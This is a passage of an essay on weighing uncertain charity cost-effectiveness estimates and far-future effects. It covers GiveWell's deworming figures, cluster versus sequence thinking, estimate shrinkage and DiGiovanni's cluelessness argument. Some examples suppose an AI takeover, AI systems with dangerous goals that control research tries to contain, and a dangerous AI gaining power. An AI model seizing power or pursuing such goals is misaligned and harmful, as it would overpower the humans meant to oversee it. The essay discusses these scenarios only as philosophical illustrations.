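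The corrected figure was probably too high because it left out the lasting effects of childhood infection. Including them lowered the estimated cost to $138, and GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80.

### Two ways to combine the same considerations

GiveWell already gave such calculations only a limited role in its choices, and after this it thought the role should perhaps be even smaller. In 2014 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained his approach in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In sequence thinking, a donor uses a single model, makes her best guess at each quantity, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the choice from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against each other, limiting the influence of any perspective that isn't robust. A perspective is robust if its conclusion would probably survive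 more information and better reasoning.

Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and one that does research to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonises space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar. She halves the vaccine charity's figure because the evidence may be too optimistic, and halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. She cuts the space charity's figure by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record.

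The vaccine charity's figure falls to a quarter of the original, and the space charity's falls to 1/8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach if colonising space would allow trillions of people to live.

A cluster thinker looking at the same facts sees that the calculation favours the space charity, but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour vaccines, and she is fairly confident about each, so she chooses vaccines. She would do the same whether the calculation favoured space research by a factor of ten or 100,000.

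The two donors differ on whether one huge, doubtful number can settle the choice. Karnofsky stresses that this is not a contrast between calculation and intuition. Both donors calculate expected values, and both rely on intuition, one to guess what colonising space would be worth and the other to judge how far to trust each perspective.

### Hanson's ten steps

Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that a single bad or missing number can ruin the result. He gives the example of the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics. In Overcoming Bias' *Break Cryonics Down*, Hanson lists ten conditions for a person frozen today to live again by 2090 as a computer simulation. They include civilisation surviving, the body staying frozen, and the simulation being someone the person could care about as much as her own child. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Hanson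 suggests 80% for nine of them and 50% for scientists having good enough models of brain cells:

0.8⁹ × 0.5 = 0.067

He calls this about 6%. He then asks what a 5% chance would be worth to someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. With future years discounted at 2%, a very long life is worth $100,000 / 0.02, or $5 million. He halves this to $2.5 million because she would only half identify with the simulation. A 5% chance of that is worth $125,000, which was about the price of the most expensive cryonics.

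Karnofsky points out that if one of the ten probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is useless. Replacing one of the 80% figures with that number cuts the total to less than one in a million. One reader of Overcoming Bias accepted Hanson's steps but gave the brain models a 0.1% chance and three other technical steps 5% or 10%. Those numbers multiply to about 1 in 7 million, which would make the chance of revival worth about 34 cents. The reader misstated the total as one in a billion and said it "seems about right", so intuition did not catch the error in a number that small.

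A chain should be this sensitive if every step is necessary, since one nearly impossible step makes the outcome nearly impossible. Karnofsky's stronger claim is that mistakes usually make unusual plans look better than they are, because people forget what could go wrong. This is plausible for a list of things that must all go right. But the deworming calculation also left out a benefit, the effect of treatment on children's development and so on their later incomes. In an account that GiveWell (2013) published, an outside reader who had worked through its spreadsheets concluded that this effect was the reason GiveWell recommended deworming at all.

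People may also spend their time on the wrong step. A writer on Econlib, an economics website, recalls Hanson explaining his equation and talking almost entirely about scientific progress. But someone who doesn't think a simulation would be her can put 0% on the last step, and then no progress in brain scanning will change the answer.

### Several models and ordinary rules

Karnofsky also argues that cluster thinking is closer to what successful forecasters do. He quotes Nate Silver, who wrote that he worried whenever his forecasts differed radically from his competitors'. By that standard, Silver should have worried about his first Trump forecast, which was far below the betting odds. Karnofsky would suspect a programming error if one part of a forecasting system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion.

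This is good evidence for combining models, but weaker evidence for limiting the influence of any one perspective when choosing between charities. Election models all estimate the same thing, and forecasters can check them against past elections. Donors have to weigh different kinds of things, such as the quality of a charity's staff and the number of people who might live in space, and nobody has scored donors on how well they do this.

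In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt added that when two equally trusted models give wildly different answers, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between them. He said the donor should look for the mistake. GiveWell did this with deworming, partly because another study had put the cost at $280 per DALY.

Karnofsky thinks ordinary rules of conduct may reflect effects that nobody has listed. People who break moral rules for the sake of a distant goal often cause harm they didn't foresee. He also imagines a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height. She should refuse however great the promised benefit, because her judgement of how much to discount the argument is impaired too. He thinks nearly everyone should apply some of this caution to strange and drastic plans, though he admits it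 can also protect bad conventions. It is less clear whether such rules are any guide to effects on the far future.

In *Beware brittle arguments*, Paul Christiano (2013) is similarly wary of arguments that something generally good is harmful. Economic growth improves people's lives, for example, but it could also increase meat consumption or accidents. He argues that such objections are usually weak because they depend on several uncertain claims and pick out one drawback while ignoring many benefits. Good developments also tend to make other good developments easier.

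If an objection needs four claims to be true, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, it has about a 6% chance of being right. Even that small chance can change the decision. Suppose growth does 1 unit of good if the objection is wrong and 20 units of harm if it is right. The expected value is then 0.9375 × 1 − 0.0625 × 20, or about −0.3. So an objection's dependence on several uncertain claims is a good reason to ignore it only when the harm isn't too large, or when there are equally speculative arguments on the other side.

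### Why rough estimates should shrink

A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate will tend to pick one she has overestimated. Suppose ten charities each do 1 unit of good, and her estimates are unbiased but typically off by 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 1.8. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019) credits James Smith and Robert Winkler with first formally describing this effect, the "optimizer's curse", in 2006. Because of this effect, deworming's place near the top of the list was itself a reason to check its figure.

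Karnofsky had proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He would move each estimate towards what experience leads a person to expect, and move rougher estimates further. For example, a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's ratings at the site's average score of 3.66. By the same rule, the new restaurant would get 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

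To do this for charities, a donor needs a "prior", the range of values she expected before she saw the estimate. Karnofsky assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves. The adjusted value is then an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation, or typical spread). He sets the average charity at 0 and the standard deviation of the prior at 1, which gives:

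adjusted value = estimate / (1 + error²)

| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

After adjustment, a fairly solid estimate of 2 is therefore higher than a very rough estimate of 10. When the error is as large as the estimate, as in the last three rows, the adjusted value never exceeds 0.5 and is close to zero for very large estimates.

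Karnofsky uses his formula to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic if he is refused. However unlikely his story is, he can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile. Under the formula, a bigger threat deserves less weight.

Estimates shrink less when the evidence is better. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* considers several independent, equally rough estimates that agree. By the same formula, 25 such estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would have a combined error of 2 and an adjusted value of 2, compared with 0.1 for a single estimate. Real estimates often share data and assumptions, so Karnofsky prefers to examine a charity from different angles and look for claims that might not match reality.

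### Choosing the prior

A donor can't look up the right prior for charities. David Barry, one of Karnofsky's readers, took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating another kind of worm and assumed this was among the best 5% for charities doing this work. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost per life saved by a factor of up to 10,000, or for about $260 if they differ by a factor of only ten.

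The shape of the prior matters too. Carl Shulman, another reader, objected that a bell curve makes very large successes almost impossible. Someone who believed in it would have to conclude that any evidence that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution in farming did vastly more good than ordinary charity, however strong, was mistaken or fake. Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve was unreasonable for numbers of lives saved, and suggested using one for their logarithm. Toby Ord thought even that made the greatest successes too improbable.

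Suppose 1 project in 1,000 does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary one. A rough estimate flags 90% of these exceptional projects and 1% of the ordinary ones. A flagged project has only about an 8% chance of being exceptional, but its expected value is still about 84 times that of an ordinary project. A donor with this prior should take a weak sign of enormous value seriously, whereas Karnofsky's formula implies that she should nearly ignore it.

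Ord also doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. If it grew only with the square root of the estimate, the adjusted value would rise from 0.5 for an estimate of 1 to 0.99 for an estimate of 100, and a larger estimate would never lead to a lower adjusted value.

Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but pointed out that this is a better way to calculate expected value, not a reason to stop maximising it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, thought Karnofsky was making the practical point that, even if maximising expected value is the right goal, explicit calculations are so hard to get right that intuition and rules of thumb often come closer to achieving it.

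Coverage Critic makes the more basic objection that it is a mistake to try to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. If so, adjusting an invented estimate with an invented prior doesn't fix the problem. Karnofsky doesn't write down a prior for charities. He thinks his brain draws on far more experience than he could name and justify, though he admits that trusting intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

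### When a limit ignores real differences

Robert Wiblin, who also commented on the 2014 essay, imagined a donor who thinks the solar system is all there is. She scores charities out of five and gives a space charity a five for the scale of its possible impact, but on balance prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The space charity's score for scale can't go above five, so she doesn't change her mind.

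Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might not switch either. But for the discovery to leave the expected value unchanged, her estimate of the chance that the charity achieves anything would also have to fall by a factor of 10²², and it is hard to see why news about distant galaxies should have that effect.

Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking is right more often but fails when the most is at stake. Suppose a donor can either do 1 unit of good for certain or take a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units. The certain option turns out better 99 times in 100, but on average it does a tenth as much good as the gamble. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the certain option is ten times better on average. Her choice should depend on whether she can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Even superforecasters' track records are little evidence of that skill.

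The philosopher Nick Beckstead worried about cases where several trivial considerations, such as rudeness and company policy, point one way and an uncertain argument about causing a nuclear meltdown points the other. He wanted the risk of a meltdown to be able to outweigh the trivial considerations. He also feared that a well-run, transparent opera charity might rank above an average vaccination charity by doing well on more criteria.

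Karnofsky answered that he doesn't simply count criteria. He thinks a very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one a lot, and a highly certain one overwhelmingly. This resolves the case of the opera charity, since a donor can be confident that saving children's lives matters more than opera. But he doesn't say how uncertain the argument about the meltdown has to be before she may set it aside.

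Some enormous differences between charities would shrink even if no limit were imposed. Shulman noted that people often make the most ambitious case for one cause and not for its rival. A donor who counts future generations when assessing space research should also ask how healthier children might affect those generations.

### Weights that nobody can see

Helen Toner, another reader, asked how to tell cluster thinking from rationalisation, since in both cases a person who loses one argument may produce another. Beckstead had the same worry about himself. If he has ten arguments for a view and someone refutes one, he can tell himself that he still has nine. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the others whenever one is seriously weakened. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes sound judgement for rationalisation and vice versa.

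Hanson had run into a similar difficulty with the economist Tyler Cowen, who couldn't believe that cryonics had even a one in a million chance of working. Hanson asked whether Cowen doubted the physics, the brain science or the institutions, and Cowen said all of it. Hanson compares this to someone who insists that flying to Times Square is faster than driving but won't estimate how long any part of the journey takes. Cowen replied that "your evaluation is as holistic as mine". Hanson's 80% figures were indeed intuitions, but unlike Cowen, the reader who gave the brain models 0.1% had shown Hanson exactly where they disagreed.

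Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even though he prefers cluster thinking for final decisions. Other people can find the mistakes in a written chain of reasoning, and a chain can lead to ideas that convention would rule out. He at first resisted the claim that aid does more good in poor countries, and some effective altruists' views about global catastrophes, because both seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He took them more seriously when he learned how much work had gone into them. He also finds that people who rely on chains ask naive questions at first but eventually understand a subject more deeply than cluster thinkers, who often start with reasonable views but improve less with study.

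At GiveWell he therefore used single chains of reasoning mainly to explore a subject, and based recommendations on several perspectives. He thought the calculations had been more useful for finding new questions than for ranking the best charities.

Outsiders have also questioned GiveWell's calculations. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* criticises GiveWell's deworming model for assuming that the economic benefits last 40 years without declining, which conflicts with data from the main study GiveWell uses. If the benefits instead fell by 10% a year (an invented figure), the total would be about a quarter as large. When another outsider listed apparent errors in GiveWell's 2022 model, Andrew, a GiveWell staff member, replied that each either wasn't an error or wouldn't change a grant decision.

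Critics can't check a cluster thinker's weights in this way unless she writes them down. Before choosing, she could list her perspectives, the option each one favours and the maximum weight each may have. She would then find it harder to give the "good organisation" perspective extra weight after learning which charity it favours.

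## Judging effects on the far future when possibilities are missing

A donor who writes down all her perspectives and their weights can still leave out something nobody has thought of. Such omissions matter more the further ahead she looks. Longtermists hold that much of the value of what people do now comes from its effects on those who will live thousands or millions of years from now. They therefore have to judge whether an action today makes the far future better, which is harder than judging whether a charity saves lives this year.

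The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, imagine someone in the Middle Ages asking how to benefit the far future. He could not have known what science would do for human welfare, so he would probably not have thought of encouraging it. He might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. Weighing his known options more carefully would not have helped him much.

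### What people have managed to predict

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, and concluded that the record is hard to learn from (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). He complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked successes or failures, which anyone can find. Among the successes, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast expected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, when the level was about 370.

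Many of the forecasts he found are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. And there is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a forecaster could have built a good record by predicting only what everyone expected.

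Better evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which examines forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and how likely borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022.

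Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. The team's reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), reports that specialists kept this lead over all the forecast periods, whatever probability counted as a warning. On borders, specialists had no such advantage, and accuracy fell faster with time. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss important facts.

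The specialists' lead also depended on how history turned out. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. They list small samples and a rushed schedule among the study's faults.

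Extending a forecast over a longer period introduces another kind of error. If nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues expect some people to add the yearly chances and get 100%, and others to average them and get 1%. Even the correct formula works only if the yearly risk stays the same, and nobody can be sure it will for a century, let alone a million years.

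So people can sometimes make useful forecasts about well-defined questions 25 years ahead. But a forecaster asked whether Pakistan will declare itself a nuclear power has only two outcomes to consider, and both are given in the question. She doesn't have to say how good each would be for the far future, or how much her own actions would change the odds.

### Being uncertain and being unaware

Being unaware of a possibility differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which someone has thought of the possibility but doesn't know how likely it is. The medieval reformer had never thought of an industrial revolution, so he had no estimate, even an uncertain one, of how much good it would do.

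The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and saw that it needs a complete list of possibilities. He describes a cook making an omelette who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth. The egg is either good or rotten, and the cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage called a problem simplified in this way a "small world". The cook is uncertain about the egg, but his small world contains everything that matters for the omelette. Savage thought it would be ridiculous to plan even a picnic by considering everything that might follow from it, and confined his theory to suitably small worlds. Judging an action's effect on the whole future is very far from a small-world problem.

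Even experts overlook possibilities. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they knew of, before anyone had thought of the better theory that later replaced it. Physicists in 1800 could not weigh Newton's theory of gravity against Einstein's, although most of their evidence fitted both. Stanford is writing about fundamental theories, so his argument gives a mechanic little reason to doubt her knowledge of cars. But a prediction about the next million years depends on what kinds of minds are possible and how civilisations behave once they can leave their planet. Our ideas about these look more like an early scientific theory than like a mechanic's knowledge.

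Discovering a new possibility can also change the relative odds of the old ones. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) gives the example of a man who sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. Because a party would explain what he saw, it makes an innocent friendship more likely relative to an affair, rather than taking an equal share of probability from each. So even if a forecaster leaves some room for surprises, the relative probabilities of the possibilities on her list may still be wrong.

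Listed outcomes can also cause problems if the forecaster has pictured them only in outline. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI takeover. The AI might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it, which would still be far more than they have now. A forecaster who writes "AI takes over" as a single branch has to give both outcomes the same value.

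### What to put in the catch-all

Suppose a forecaster scores each outcome of an action by how much better or worse it is than what would happen if she did nothing. The outcomes she has listed average +1, and she gives a probability of 0.3 to outcomes she hasn't listed. If those average *u*, the value of the action is:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × *u*

This is negative when *u* is below −0.7 / 0.3, or about −2.3. The table shows how the break-even point depends on the probability of the unlisted outcomes.

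| Probability of unlisted outcomes | The action is harmful overall if they average below |
|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | −19 |
| 0.1 | −9 |
| 0.3 | −2.3 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 |

She has no obvious way to choose either number. The missing branches that worried the reactor engineers were unknown routes to a known outcome, a melted core. They had some idea how bad that would be, and they could eventually check their total against the accident record. The far-future forecaster is missing the outcomes themselves, so she doesn't know how good or bad they are, and she won't have a record to check against in time. If she thinks the missing outcomes could have a total probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and an average value anywhere from −5 to +5, the action could be worth anything from −2 to +3.

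DiGiovanni doubts that the outcomes a forecaster has thought of are a fair sample of the rest, because people come across ideas through their interests, their friends and whatever they happen to read. People who like to act may think mostly of reasons to act, while cautious people think of dangers. Suppose eight of the ten considerations the forecaster knows about favour an action. If she is twice as likely to notice a favourable consideration as an unfavourable one, about two-thirds of all the considerations favour it. If she is five times as likely, only about 44% do. She can't measure her own bias, because that would require a list of the considerations she failed to notice.

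### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni concludes that we cannot determine which actions make the future better on the whole, whether we use models or intuitions. He addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues from three premises. First, to prefer one action to another because of its consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would find it better. Second, someone who understands the consequences too vaguely has no such reason. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole future is that vague.

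He represents this vagueness with ranges. One of his examples is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have dangerous goals. He supposes that someone's work on it could change the chance of a lasting AI takeover by −2 to +1 percentage points. The work might raise the chance by making AI companies complacent or AI more capable. If a takeover is 100 units worse than the alternative, the work is worth somewhere between +2 and −1 units.

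Someone who takes the midpoint of that range gets +0.5 and does the research. DiGiovanni says that person has no reason to choose the midpoint over any other number. Under his rule, one action is better than another only if it does better on every reasonable set of numbers, so the research is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor equal to it.

Under this rule, the verdict can depend heavily on the worst number that anyone is willing to call reasonable. If the range ran from −2 to −0.1 percentage points, the research would be worth doing by the same rule. DiGiovanni says that he pulled his numbers "out of thin air" to show that nobody can justify narrower ranges. That leaves anyone who thinks the research is good with the burden of justifying one, but because the numbers are invented, the example doesn't show that the range should include harm. A critic who knows how AI companies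 respond to safety research could reasonably dispute whether it should.

DiGiovanni argues that intuition doesn't solve this problem, even though a person can sense that an action is good without estimating anything. His argument follows from the conditions for skilled intuition that Kahneman and Klein agreed on. Its strongest part is that nobody has ever seen how an action turned out across the whole future, so nobody's intuition about it has had any feedback. The feedback people do have is discouraging, because altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned a plan from good to bad. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems that might have feelings may later realise that public sympathy could help a dangerous system gain power.

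### Whether the unlisted effects cancel out

One reply is that unlisted effects are as likely to be good as bad, so a forecaster can ignore them. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill as saying that the chance of doing harm through remote side effects and the chance of doing more good than expected cancel out. In the worked example, *u* would then be zero and the action would be worth +0.7.

Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) helps show when this reply works. Suppose you help an old woman across the road and hold up a few drivers. They get home slightly later and conceive different children as a result, and one of those children may be the ancestor of a tyrant. But a tyrant is just as likely to descend from the children they would otherwise have had. For every such story about harm from helping, there is an equally plausible one about harm from not helping, and Greaves thinks it is reasonable to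 let these effects cancel.

Distributing bed nets against malaria helps more children survive, which may make the population larger, although parents who expect their children to live may decide to have fewer. A larger population may use up resources and cause conflict, or it may produce more scientists. These are specific reasons to expect lasting effects in one direction or the other, and they aren't symmetrical. Greaves calls this "complex cluelessness". Being unable to tell which effects are larger doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out.

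MacAskill was talking about actions that change who gets born, as in the old woman's case, and he seems right about those. It is less clear which case unlisted possibilities resemble. If a forecaster knew nothing about them, they would balance out, as the possible effects of the drivers' children do. DiGiovanni argues that she does know that her list is probably biased, and that discovering one new danger should change what she expects from the possibilities she still hasn't found, so that they no longer balance.

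Robi Rahman commented on DiGiovanni's post that this was good news, because a forecaster who learns which way her estimate was wrong can correct it. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine it.

The point about future discoveries is weaker than the point about bias. A forecaster should expect some discoveries to make her more optimistic and others to make her more pessimistic. By the averaging rule that Carlsmith applied to AI risk, these have to balance out in her current expectations. So even if a discovery would upset the balance, zero could still be the right estimate now. But if she already suspects that she notices favourable considerations more easily, zero is too high, and she doesn't know by how much. She can't use the ordinary moral rules that Karnofsky relies on for unlisted effects to work out the size of the error, because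 those rules come from experience of effects that people lived to see.

Adding a small benefit to one of two options can show whether someone thinks their unknown effects cancel or just doesn't know which option is better. If the options are equally good, the added benefit should settle the choice, just as someone choosing between two identical tins of soup will take the one that costs a penny less. But suppose someone can't decide whether funding bed nets or AI research is better for the far future. Learning that the bed nets will also give ten people a pleasant afternoon wouldn't settle it. Most people who think about the far future seem to be in this position, which suggests they don't believe the unknown effects cancel.

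### Whether extinction is easier to judge

Longtermists often reply that they don't need to follow every consequence, because some outcomes last. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has an effect that doesn't fade. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the vagueness DiGiovanni describes could be severe enough to matter here. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100.

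DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such efforts could backfire. He separates two things that a person has to get right. The outcome she is aiming at has to be better than the alternative, and her action has to bring it closer without doing more damage elsewhere. Suppose she is 80% sure of each, independently. Her action helps if she is right about both, or wrong about both:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

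So she should be only 68% sure that she is making the future better, even though both judgements seemed fairly safe.

Most people will be much more than 80% sure that human extinction would be bad, with good reason if they are thinking of the eight billion people who would die. But the longtermist's case depends mainly on the value of everything that would come afterwards. That is harder to judge, because it depends on how much suffering future civilisations would contain and on who else, if anyone, would settle the same part of space.

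Whether an action makes extinction less likely depends on the danger. Astronomers understand asteroid orbits well, so searching for asteroids is among the most reliable ways to reduce extinction risk. But even in this case, Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Efforts to influence AI companies or governments involve far less familiar mechanisms, and people who want to prevent the same catastrophe disagree about whether particular efforts help. The reply therefore works best for the extinction risks that people already had the strongest reasons to reduce for the sake of those now alive.

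### Whether a best guess is better than none

Soares objects that people have to choose anyway. Doing nothing is also a choice, and someone with a gun to her head will name a number even if she doubts its precision. DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose, but says this doesn't give them a reason to think their choice is better for the world. They could choose on other grounds that his argument doesn't challenge, such as honesty, compassion or loyalty to their friends.

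The philosopher Adam Elga, who led the experiment on dividing money among catastrophes, has a more precise objection to vague probabilities. Suppose someone will say only that a hypothesis has a probability between 10% and 80%. You offer her a bet that loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, then immediately offer her another that wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet looks bad at one end of her range, so her vague probabilities allow her to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

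DiGiovanni replies that arguments of this kind assume a person must ignore her earlier choices when she makes the next one. She can instead plan to take both bets. That seems a fair answer, and few choices about the far future come in pairs that guarantee a gain.

Gregory Lewis, another critic, argues from the forecasting record. People do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, often without being able to say how, so he thinks their guesses about which actions do more good should also be better than nothing. But the record covers questions whose possible answers are listed in advance and whose results arrive within a few years, or at most 25. It is evidence that intuition can take in more than a person can write down, but it doesn't show that this holds for possibilities unlike anything the person has met.

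Being slightly better than chance wouldn't be enough in any case. Suppose someone correctly guesses whether an action is good 51% of the time. If her good choices each gain 1 unit and her mistakes each cost 1.1, she loses on average:

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 1.1 = −0.029

Someone judging effects on the far future needs some idea of how large her mistakes are as well as how many she makes, and the largest are likely to come from possibilities she missed.

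Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that nobody has a complete list of outcomes in ordinary life either, yet people aren't clueless about whether to take a job or cross a road. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, and that a person should suspend judgement once her answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't require suspending judgement about every decision that affects the future. Someone judging whether a vaccine stockpile will reduce pandemic deaths over the next twenty years can study mechanisms and past epidemics, but has no such evidence about whether it will improve the next million years. DiGiovanni says we are probably clueless about how any two actions compare over that longer period. His examples can't establish a claim that broad, but his opponents haven't shown how anyone could be confident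 about even one such comparison.

What a longtermist should do depends on which reply she accepts. DiGiovanni points out that someone who sets aside all the effects she can't judge should arguably work on problems whose results arrive soon, since those are the effects she can still judge. If she instead trusts her best guess about the whole future, her guess must cover strange possibilities as well as familiar effects, including what alien civilisations would do with the space that humans leave empty.

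He also suggests an experiment that could inform both sides. Researchers could compare the accuracy of forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often someone discovers a consideration that overturns earlier conclusions. If a method stayed accurate in the fields where such discoveries are most common, that would be at least weak evidence that its users' guesses can allow for what they haven't thought of.
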